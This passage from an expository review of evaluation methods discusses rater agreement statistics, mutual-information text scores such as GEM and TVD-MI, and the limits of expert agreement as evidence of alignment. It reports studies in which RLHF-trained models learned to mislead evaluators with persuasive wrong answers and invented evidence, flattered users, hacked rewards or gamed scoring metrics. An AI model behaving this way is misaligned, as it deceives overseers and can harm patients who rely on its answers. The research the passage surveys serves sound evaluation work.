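Information Agreement also behaves strangely when a rater uses only one label. The original formula doesn't work if the table contains a zero, so Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2020), in *Computing Information Agreement*, replace each zero with a tiny number and take the limit as that number approaches zero. If one rater gives every item the same label and the other uses m of the n available labels, the result is (n − m)/n. On a five-point scale, an expert who gives every answer a 1 and another who gives every answer a 5 would therefore get 0.80. With the same ratings on a ten-point scale, the value would rise to 0.90.

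The 2023 paper acknowledges that Information Agreement has no reference values yet, so it is unclear what counts as a high score. The basic problem with using the coefficient to measure agreement is that it doesn't distinguish agreement from dependence, so two radiologists who always gave opposite diagnoses would get a perfect score.

Information Agreement and kappa usually lead to similar conclusions. In *Beyond kappa*, Casagrande and colleagues compared pairs of machine-learning models on six datasets, and the correlation between the two coefficients was at least 0.92 on five of them.

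### When to compute both

With two labels, there is no reason to compute mutual information if the paper publishes the full table. It is worth computing with three or more unordered labels, especially if the raters might have understood the label names differently or a program might have mixed up the codes. It is also useful when experts sort answers into groups they name themselves, because adjusted mutual information doesn't need matching names, while kappa requires someone to match one expert's groups to the other's first.

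Total-variation mutual information is easiest to compare with |kappa| × (1 − p_e), because they are on the same scale. If they are equal, every matching cell deviates from chance in one direction and every other cell deviates in the opposite direction or not at all. In Table D, both are 0.28. When Expert 2 becomes one point stricter, total-variation mutual information stays at 0.28 but the kappa term falls to 0.08.

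A gap like this can also arise by chance. Independent raters who score 50 items on five equally common points would have an average gap of about 0.17, so the researcher should compare the real gap with the gaps in shuffled data. If the real gap is clearly larger, the researcher can then look for off-diagonal cells with many more items than independence predicts. Those cells show which labels the raters are swapping, and the raters can explain what they meant by those labels.

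If the researcher finds that someone reversed two codes, they can correct them and recompute kappa. If nobody can explain the pattern, the researcher should test the proposed relabelling on new answers, because five labels can be rearranged in 120 ways and choosing whichever gives the highest kappa would exaggerate agreement. The same applies to an automated judge whose labels predict the experts' labels but don't match them. Such a judge may still be useful after relabelling, but the researcher shouldn't report its original labels as agreeing with the experts.

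## Mutual-information scores for free text

Two doctors who respond to the same patient's question will almost never write identical answers. A table of matching texts would have at most one entry in each cell, so researchers couldn't compute kappa or mutual information from it. Instead, they use a language model to estimate how much one text reveals about another. They compare the text being evaluated, called the candidate, with another text, called the reference. The reference should be an independent attempt at the same task, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

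### Peer prediction and the data-processing inequality

These scores grew out of peer prediction, a field of game theory that studies how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. If raters are paid to agree, they can earn well by accepting every answer unread when most answers are acceptable. A rater who thinks the majority is wrong about an answer will also lose money by saying so.

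Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed a different payment in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. It equals the mutual information between a rater's reports and a colleague's. A rater who accepts everything earns nothing, because a constant label provides no information about anyone else's labels. They showed that if raters label enough items, honest reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other raters do.

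The argument depends on the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the reference, X the candidate, and X′ a version of the candidate that someone rewrote without looking at the task or the reference again. Then

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewriting an answer, such as by polishing its prose or adding filler, can lose information about the reference but can't add any. Similarly, if Expert 1 in Table A reversed a random 10% of verdicts, the two experts' expected agreement would fall from 80% to 74%, and the information their verdicts share would fall from 0.278 to 0.173 bits.

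Some changes, such as reversing every verdict, ruin the report without losing any of the shared information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment scheme designed to elicit honest reports can pay strictly more for the truth than for a consistent relabelling like this, unless it uses prior knowledge about the labels.

Robertson (2026) points out in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* that the information two reports share also understates what each one reveals about the task. Suppose half of the answers are bad and two experts each judge 90% of answers correctly, making their mistakes independently. Each expert's verdict carries 0.53 bits about whether an answer is bad, but the two verdicts share only 0.32 bits, because mistakes by either expert reduce the shared information. A low score can therefore result from a poor reference report as well as a poor candidate report.

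Robertson suggests replacing the reference with repeated runs of the same model. In the simplest version, the researcher saves one answer and runs the model on the same task again. If the new answer differs in type, the score is −1. If it has the same type, the researcher runs the model on randomly drawn tasks until that type appears again, and the score is the number of these runs minus one. The average score equals a form of mutual information between task and answer. The number of runs has no upper limit, but letting the number vary can also save effort. Aznag and colleagues found a measure that needs fewer than three pairs of reports on average.

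Repeated runs can't reveal a consistent mistake. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time someone asks about a drug could still get the highest possible score, since the question fully determines its answers.

### GEM

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can also assign a probability to a whole text. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used this to build GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information:

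GEM = log P(reference, given the candidate) − log P(reference)

Suppose a doctor's reference tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen before surgery. If the candidate makes that text 30 times as likely under the model, the score is log2(30), or about 4.9 bits. GEM builds on the generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM), which can score a candidate by how well it predicts the reference, without subtracting the baseline.

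One text can also help predict another because they share a style, so GPT-4o first rewrites both in a uniform style. A variant called GEM-S also gives the model a synopsis of the task, such as a paper's abstract, when it computes both probabilities. A candidate then gets no credit for repeating the synopsis.

Xu and colleagues first tested GEM on about 180 reviews that students had written of 30 project proposals in a machine-learning course. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The researchers scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal, and computed Spearman correlations with the grades:

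| Score | Correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o examiner (an automated judge) | 0.54 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.43 |
| GEM without the rewriting step | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | −0.24 |

With this many reviews, the top correlations each have a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, so the examiner's lead over GEM-S could be due to chance. The grades also came from only one instructor, so the study can't show how closely a second would have agreed with them.

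The second test used human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, one review was the candidate and two others were references. The researchers then damaged the candidate or dressed it up, and measured how far its score moved, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
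| Delete sentences, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

Deleting sentences changed the examiner's scores much more than GEM's, and rephrasing and padding raised the examiner's scores only slightly. The examiner's serious failure was to score the abstract-only reviews, written by a model that had not seen the full papers, well above the human reviews.

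GEM's resistance to manipulation depended on the model that did the rewriting. When Llama 3.2 90B replaced GPT-4o in that step, the correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27. Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 then raised GEM by 0.12, and padding raised it by 0.14. Results for GEM without any rewriting would show how much this step matters, but the paper prints the same three numbers for the three kinds of damage as for the three manipulations, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

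### TVD-MI

Robertson and Koyejo use a model that only has to answer a question about two texts. The model, which they call a critic, reads the pair and decides whether both texts come from the same source, for example whether they summarize the same article. The score is

TVD-MI = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

If the critic recognizes 90% of the matching pairs and 85% of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.75. Guessing gives 0 on average.

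This is another form of the total-variation mutual information from the previous section. A critic that sees only the two experts' verdicts in Table A and answers "same source" whenever they match judges 80% of the real pairs correctly. If we shuffle the answers, half of the pairs still match by chance, so the critic judges only the other 50% correctly. Its score is 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30, the same as the value in the table. Nobody knows the true value for texts, but an imperfect critic's long-run score can only be lower.

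There is a statistical reason to use total variation instead of Shannon information. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, without assumptions about how the texts vary, the amount of Shannon information that can be certified from a sample grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size. Their formula gives a limit of about 15 nats for 300 pairs at reasonable confidence, however much information the texts share. Total variation can't exceed 1, and even a modest sample could in principle be enough to certify a value close to 1.

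Their main experiment covered two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and one peer-review dataset. For each, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts under about 30 prompts. Some prompts asked for faithful work or an unusual style, and others for distortion or minimal effort. The researchers tested whether two faithful texts scored higher than a faithful text paired with a bad one. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores above a randomly chosen mixed pair, where 0.5 is chance.

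TVD-MI had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 on nine datasets but only 0.54 on peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge with access to the source text, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 on the same nine and 0.48 on peer reviews. The judge did better than TVD-MI on one dataset, German–English book translations.

The researchers labelled texts as good or bad based on the prompts, not on expert ratings. Some of these labels are debatable. For translation, they classed a prompt for "simple words a child could understand" as low effort, and poetic and humorous translations as good-faith work. An expert judging answers for patients might well reverse those labels.

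The average scores for particular kinds of text are more informative than the AUC:

| Text | TVD-MI | Judge with the source |
|---|---|---|
| News summary by a human | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| News summary, faithful prompt | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| News summary with hints of a conspiracy | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| News summary with altered facts | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Peer review by a human | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Peer review, faithful prompt | 0.90 | 0.70 |
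| Peer review with altered results | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Peer review, low effort | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Among the peer reviews, TVD-MI barely separated faithful reviews from ones that misreported the paper's results, and it scored both higher than real human reviews. This isn't surprising, since a review with false results is still obviously about the same paper. The same problem would arise with the 100 patient answers, because an answer that recommends ten times the right dose still clearly addresses the same question.

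Robertson and Koyejo also repeated part of the study with Llama 3.3 70B as both critic and judge. On the two datasets they used, the judge that was given the source text separated good texts from bad ones by 4.7 and 9.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 and 6.7 for TVD-MI. These were the only two datasets on which the judge had led by this measure with GPT-4o-mini, so the result doesn't show that changing the model hurts TVD-MI in particular.

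TVD-MI works better for ranking systems than for judging single texts. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) averaged each prompt's scores over many items before comparing faithful prompts with bad ones. The AUC was 0.97 for summaries of medical papers and 0.94 for translations, but still only 0.65 for peer reviews. Rankings from two different critic models correlated at 0.87.

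### The statement-level score

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared these methods on the same data and added a new one. It splits the reference into separate claims and asks a language model whether the candidate supports each of them. It then does the same with references from unrelated tasks:

score = share of the matching reference's claims supported − share of unrelated references' claims supported

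Suppose a doctor's reference makes eight claims and the candidate supports six. The candidate also supports one of eight claims in a reference about a different illness, because both tell the patient to see a doctor if symptoms persist. The score is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, with the subtraction removing credit for advice that would fit almost any question.

In the study, a score should have two properties. Statistical alignment means the score correlates with human ratings. Strategic alignment means it falls when a text loses relevant information and doesn't rise when someone rewrites the text to get a higher score. Both terms describe the scoring method, not whether the model that wrote the text has acceptable goals.

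The researchers used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, four of which had numerical human ratings. They ran 37 tests with degraded texts and 30 with manipulated ones. A score failed a degradation test if it didn't fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if it rose significantly. The first four columns of numbers are Spearman correlations with human ratings:

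| Score | Student reviews (534) | Student reviews (165) | SummEval | Medical answers | Degradations failed, of 37 | Manipulations failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
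| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |

The statement-level score's average correlation with human ratings over the four datasets is 0.28, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5-mini as a judge. The paper describes the score as competitive on human ratings, which is fair for the medical answers but generous elsewhere. The 0.28 is probably a little high, because the score is the best of several new combinations that the researchers tried on these same datasets.

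The manipulation results are much stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 tests as a judge, but none when the researchers used it to compute the statement-level score. Because the model was the same in both cases, the improvement must come from the question they asked it and the comparison with unrelated references.

A score can pass manipulation tests by hardly reacting to anything. One that gave every text the same number would pass all 30 manipulation tests and fail all 37 degradation tests. Insensitivity partly explains TVD-MI's perfect record on the manipulation tests. TVD-MI failed 15 degradation tests, and its margin of error in the manipulation tests was about 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations, enough to hide a small increase. The statement-level score passed both kinds of test, so insensitivity can't explain its results.

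In one degradation, the researchers reversed a review's verdict, for instance from accept to reject, while keeping its topic and vocabulary. TVD-MI didn't fall significantly on two of the three datasets where they tried this, because the reversed review is still recognizably about the same paper. True mutual information wouldn't have to fall either, as with the expert who reverses every verdict. The statement-level score did fall, because it measures whether the texts have the same meaning.

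Some of the judges' failures may not be mistakes. In the rephrasing test, the instructions let the model reorganize a review as long as it added no facts and kept the reviewer's stance. If quality includes coherence, a better organized review may deserve a higher score, but the study has no human ratings of the rewritten texts to check this. Rephrasing conference reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.25 standard deviations, GPT-5-mini's by 0.17, and GEM's by 0.07, which was enough for GEM to fail the test.

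The "surface reports", which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited context, have a similar problem. For summaries, the context was the article's headline and first paragraph, so the results should be worse. For medical questions, it was apparently just the question, which is all most chatbots get. The judges scored these new medical answers about one standard deviation above the originals for GPT-5-mini and slightly more for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new answers may simply have been better.

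### Where the guarantee fails

Under the data-processing inequality, manipulating texts cannot raise their true mutual information, but researchers only have estimates. If the average estimate is off by at most ε for both the original and the manipulated texts, manipulation can raise the average score by up to 2ε, because the originals' score may be ε too low and the manipulated texts' score ε too high. Nobody knows how large ε is for a manipulation that is new to the model. Xu and colleagues' 2026 study used fixed manipulations in its tests and recommends adding an adversary that searches for new ones.

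The estimates can also vary widely with the model that computes the probabilities. In Xu and colleagues' 2024 study, conference reviews by Claude 3 Opus had an average GEM of 60.9 with Llama 3.1 8B and 25.8 with the 70B version. The rankings of the 20 models that wrote reviews were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.93. A GEM score is therefore useful for comparing models under the same setup, but its value means little as an amount of information.

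The inequality doesn't apply when the writer goes back to the source. A writer can make the text share more information with the reference by adding as much source-specific detail as possible, useful or not. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test this attack and that it could raise the score while making the text worse for readers. In a mild version from the 2024 GEM study, several models outscored the human reviewers on GEM, possibly because they repeated the papers' own lists of strengths and limitations, which human reviewers tend to skip. When the researchers gave the scoring model those lists in advance, the human reviewers scored higher.

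An answer to a patient that copies every side effect from the drug's leaflet would probably benefit in the same way. The statement-level score has a more dangerous flaw, because it counts only the claims in the reference. If the candidate answer supports all eight of the doctor's claims but also tells the patient to double the dose when the pain gets worse, the score stays the same unless that advice contradicts one of the eight. A developer who uses this score for medical answers needs a separate check for harmful additions.

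All of these scores also assume that the candidate and the reference are independent once we know the task. If the doctor and the model rely on the same outdated guideline, they share its errors, and those errors raise the score just as correct advice would. References therefore have the same shared-bias problem as expert panels.

The problem is worse when models write the references, because models with similar training data probably make similar mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn that if every human reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GEM could unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. They conclude that the references must contain original human writing, which reduces the savings that make an automatic score attractive. The news summaries in Robertson and Koyejo's study are consistent with this concern, since GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the texts in the comparison and its faithful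 summaries scored higher than the human ones. However, its summaries were 2.4 times as long, which alone would increase the overlap.

### Whether the scores add information to agreement

The statement-level score is similar in form to kappa's numerator, p_o − p_e. It is the agreement between two texts minus the agreement expected with an unrelated text. TVD-MI has the same structure, but its critic checks for a common source instead of common claims. When experts write the references, both scores measure a form of agreement between the model and the experts.

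These scores can add information that the ratings don't contain. A rating of "acceptable" doesn't show what the expert would have told the patient. If all three experts on a panel overlook a missing warning, they will agree perfectly, but a reference that another doctor wrote before seeing the model's answer may include the warning and lower the answer's score.

The modest correlations with human ratings don't show whether the score captures information that the ratings miss. With a correlation of 0.2, much of the variation in the score is unrelated to the ratings, and that variation could be extra information, noise or both. The direct test is whether the score helps predict an outside criterion, such as verified errors, once we know the expert ratings. This requires all three measures for the same texts.

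None of the studies discussed here ran that test, although someone else may have. The GEM study and the 2026 comparison had human ratings but no verified errors. Robertson and Koyejo had neither, because their prompts defined which texts were good.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a score with the same formula as GEM on 37,079 questions, without giving the scoring method the known answers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter automated judge worked less well.

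This is good evidence that a mutual-information score can track correctness, at least on exam-style questions where honest models are often right. Qiu and colleagues also found that automated judges did worse than chance at predicting honesty when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size, while the mutual-information score still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. But the study had no expert ratings to control for, so it can't show whether the score adds information beyond what an expert panel would provide. It also leaves collusion between models largely to future work.

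A developer could run the direct test on the patient answers. Other doctors would write the references without seeing the model's answers, and a pharmacist who didn't know the ratings or scores would check each answer against drug labels and current guidelines. The answers that the panel accepted are the most useful, because the experts missed any errors in them. The developer would check whether accepted answers with errors have lower scores than those without.

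One hundred answers would be too few. If the panel accepts 80 and the pharmacist finds errors in eight of those, a useless score would have an AUC of 0.5 with a 95% margin of about 0.21, so only an AUC above roughly 0.71 would be convincing. With 360 accepted answers and 36 errors, the margin would be about 0.10.

Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because expert ratings are noisy. Suppose the score and one expert's rating measure exactly the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.40 and independent errors, and that this quality correlates at 0.5 with verified accuracy. The score would still correlate with accuracy at 0.22 after we controlled for the expert's rating, and at 0.13 after we controlled for the average of three experts' ratings. It would add information only as a fourth expert would. The developer should therefore also test whether adding the mutual-information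 score to the panel's ratings improves the prediction of errors more than adding a fourth expert's ratings or an automated judge's.

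## What expert agreement can and cannot show about alignment

Suppose the experts on the hypothetical panel accept 98 of the 100 patient answers and agree on which two to reject. It is tempting to conclude that the model is aligned, in the sense that it does what doctors and patients want. That conclusion needs several further assumptions:

- Answers that experts agree are good really are good.
- Experts who give an answer the same rating do so for the same reasons.
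- Qualified experts share one standard, so their disagreements are mistakes.
- The model will behave in use as it behaved in the sample.
- If an automated judge rates further answers, it won't share the model's mistakes.

None of these follows from a high kappa, which supports only the more modest claim that the experts can apply the rubric consistently. This is worth establishing because a count of unsafe answers means very little if two experts can't agree on which answers are unsafe.

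### Persuasive wrong answers

Even experts who don't share an outdated guideline may agree on a wrong answer, because the model has learned to write wrong answers that people accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences between outputs, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. This process rewards answers that raters are likely to approve of, whether or not they are correct.

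Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its choice, and another to write programs. People then judged whether each output was correct, with three minutes for a question and ten for a program. The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training:

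| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and the evaluators in the second row ended up with a higher error rate than that.

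Agreement between evaluators wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If two evaluators judged wrong answers independently, each approving them at the average rates in the first row, the share that both approved would rise from 22% before training to 49% after. The share on which they gave the same verdict would also rise, from 50% to 58%, even though their accuracy fell.

The evaluators' verdicts probably weren't independent. On the programming task, two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but an evaluator's verdict correlated with correctness at only 0.49. If the evaluators had shared nothing except some ability to recognize correct programs, the first correlation would have been about 0.49² = 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from something else. One likely source is that they checked programs in the same way, since in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per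 program.

Training also made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Experts rating coherence would probably have given the trained model a higher score, and that score would have been accurate, because its arguments did fit together better.

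The study is a harsh test of human judgment because evaluators had only three minutes, far too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and were freelancers and students rather than specialists. The reward for programs was also designed to imitate how the evaluators checked them. Experts with an hour per answer should do much better. But the flawed reward does seem to be why the models misled people, since models trained on actual correctness did so far less often. A developer using an expert panel should therefore check whether the model was trained on similar ratings, because high ratings are weaker evidence if it was.

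Wen and colleagues themselves relied on human agreement to identify wrong answers to the reading questions. They counted as correct the answer that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. Agreement among these careful readers exposed the errors of hurried ones. Agreement can therefore be useful, but its value depends on the conditions under which people reach it.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) later called the result in the first row a "performance illusion" because approval rose by 9.4 points while the measure of correctness fell by 1.8. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in models trained to persuade. Their fabrications became more obvious during training, but the models became worse at recognizing them. Experts might catch more of these fabrications, but asking the model to check its own claims would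 help less.

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence for this and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. One possible remedy is to train models by having them debate each other in front of a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this training reduces reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing the task well. The feedback in that study came from an AI, so the result may not carry over to human experts.

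Ratings can also depend on what people expect before they see any output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with a language model. Each person first saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as stronger or weaker than it was. People who read the description of a stronger model began with a higher opinion of it, and the difference narrowed with use but didn't disappear. The descriptions didn't affect the quality of people's work.

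Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in opinion were unrelated to the quality of a person's work (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two scales), but were related to whether the model had met that person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50). The second result is limited evidence because saying that the model met expectations is nearly another rating of the same experience by the same person, so we would expect the two to go together. The effect of the description is better evidence because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

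These were ordinary users giving an overall opinion of a model, and experts who score separate answers against a rubric may be less susceptible. Still, hiding the model's name, as in the visual-field study, takes almost no effort.

### Equal ratings for different reasons

Two experts may accept an answer that tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, one because the advice is medically right and the other because it is cautious. Their ratings match, but they will disagree when the model gives the same advice to a patient with a mild cold. A rating covers only the answer being rated, so a developer needs to know the expert's reason to predict what the expert would want from the model in other cases.

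In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) asked two cybersecurity experts and two language models to rate 71 short technical explanations with the same rubric and justify each rating. Cotoranu compared the justifications by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are when represented as lists of numbers. The two experts' justifications were less alike than the two models', even when the experts had given the same rating.

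Language models tend to write in similar ways, so their justifications could be close in style without resting on better reasons. Two experts can also express the same objection in very different words. With only two models and two experts, the study can't separate these explanations or show that the models understood the rubric better.

*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about automatic similarity scores. Experts picked the odd one out among a few ideas, showing which ideas they considered alike, and the researchers tested whether automatic methods matched those choices. The ideas came from two educational datasets, one on interpreting students' mathematical reasoning and one on feedback. Most methods missed distinctions that mattered to the experts. A language model used as a judge did 11–18% better than the other methods but still fell short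 of the experts. Nam and colleagues recommend using it to sort cases before human review, not to replace that review.

A small panel can avoid comparing free text by having each expert choose a main reason for rejection from a short list. In Table A, both experts rejected the same 40 answers. If they gave the same main reason for 35 of them, the developer knows what to fix, but if they did so for only ten, fixing what one expert disliked may leave the other just as dissatisfied. The reasons are nominal labels, so the developer can compute kappa for them too.

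Agreement on the ratings is still necessary. If the experts can't agree on which answers to reject, there is little point in asking whether they rejected them for the same reason.

### When qualified experts disagree

Low agreement may reflect a real difference in professional standards, though it usually looks like a fault in the raters or the rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models gave to mental health questions. They first practiced with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.087 and 0.295.

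The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 92% of the answers a score of 2, while Expert A gave only threes, fours and fives. If a score of 2 counts as a failure, the models failed on at least 92% of answers according to Expert C and on practically none according to Expert A. A failure rate for boundaries is therefore meaningless unless we know whose standard it used.

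In interviews afterward, Expert C said an answer needed an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and more training with the rubric probably wouldn't have changed either psychiatrist's mind.

Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. The negative value mainly reflects a constant offset between raters, since Expert A's average score was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others scored it low. The intraclass correlation contradicts this because it was low but positive, so on average the raters' scores moved slightly together from answer to answer.

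Their account of the harm ratings is harder to trust because the method section defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but in the results they interpret a high harm score as more harm. Expert C's averages on the two harm factors were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three experts. If 5 is the best score, Expert C thought the answers were safer than the other two experts did. Scores this close to the top of the scale would also lower the intraclass correlation by restricting the range.

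Raters disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, and least about answers on ADHD, at 0.46. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and not every other study finds less agreement on safety. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians agreed more about safety than about which response they preferred overall. The same raters can also agree much more on one question than on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts who rated 60 items had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on one quality and 0.40 on another.

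Jafari and colleagues argue against adjudication, where experts discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label. Long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgments. Adjudication also makes sense only if there is a right answer to find, and experts may disagree about values. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping each expert's ratings, recording the clinical approach behind them, and sending the most disputed kinds of answers to a person for review.

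Averages can hide important differences, as the scoring rule in the maternal health study could have done. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared clinicians' ratings with those of an automated judge, using the labels "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" and "High Potential for Harm". In the most common type of disagreement, about 46 of 232 cases, the judge chose "High Potential for Harm" and the clinician chose "Best Practice". Averaging the two ratings would give the middle label, which neither chose.

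But there are also good arguments for adjudication. Some disagreements are mistakes, as when one expert overlooks a wrong dose, and discussion can fix those. The developer also eventually has to decide whether the chatbot includes a reminder that it is an AI. And three ratings are too few to show how opinion varies across the profession. If one of three experts rejects an answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who would reject it runs from about 1% to 91%.

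The best policy is probably to resolve disagreements about facts and preserve disagreements about standards. For boundaries, experts could use the rubric to check whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and they should be able to do this with almost perfect agreement. Whether to require that statement is a separate decision, and the developer can report who made it and why. A developer who instead averages Expert A's 4 with Expert C's 2 is also making a decision about standards, but without disclosing it.

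The study can't show how much of the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistently they would rate the same answer. Their later explanations may also be more orderly than their original judgments. But for boundaries, Expert C's ratings were so uniform that random error can't explain much of the disagreement.

If one psychiatrist's standard requires something that another's doesn't, a developer's claim that "the model is aligned with psychiatrists" has no clear meaning. The developer can still claim that the model meets a particular written standard, as long as experts can apply that standard consistently.

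### From sampled answers to conduct

Experts read only a sample of a model's answers, so even if they judge every one correctly, the model's failure rate remains uncertain. Suppose all 100 patient answers are safe. If the model gives unsafe answers at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in the sample is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the data are compatible with any failure rate up to roughly 3%. (The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7%.) At a 3% failure rate, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would give about 300 unsafe answers daily.

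For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of answers. It is higher if the experts sometimes miss an unsafe answer:

| Answers rated, all judged safe | Upper limit on the failure rate | Limit if the panel misses half of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |

In the worst case, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 70% of wrong answers. If the panel missed failures that often, finding none in 100 answers would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

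These limits assume that the developer sampled the answers at random from the situations in which people will use the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption often fails because behavior in use depends on the model, the software around it, and the setting. They describe two medical tools built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before answering. The tools behave differently, and no test of the model alone can distinguish them.

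They also tested three leading models with four sets of instructions, in 180 conversations. One set, which instructed the model to help users verify its answers, raised one model's score for this to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. So a developer can't assume instructions that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

The other part of their evidence is an audit of alignment benchmarks. Two coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction with users, and none of the 11 benchmarks in the main audit measured whether the model helps users check its answers. The coders' kappa of 0.85 covers 88 scores, but these aren't independent because they come from only 11 benchmarks. (An extension to 16 benchmarks gave 0.87.) Kappa for how a model handles unclear requests was 0.577, which establishes very little with only 11 items.

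The audit's kappa shows that two trained people could apply the rubric in much the same way, but not that the rubric's eight aspects are the ones that matter in use. Without the kappa, though, readers would have no reason to think a score of 0 reflected anything beyond one person's opinion.

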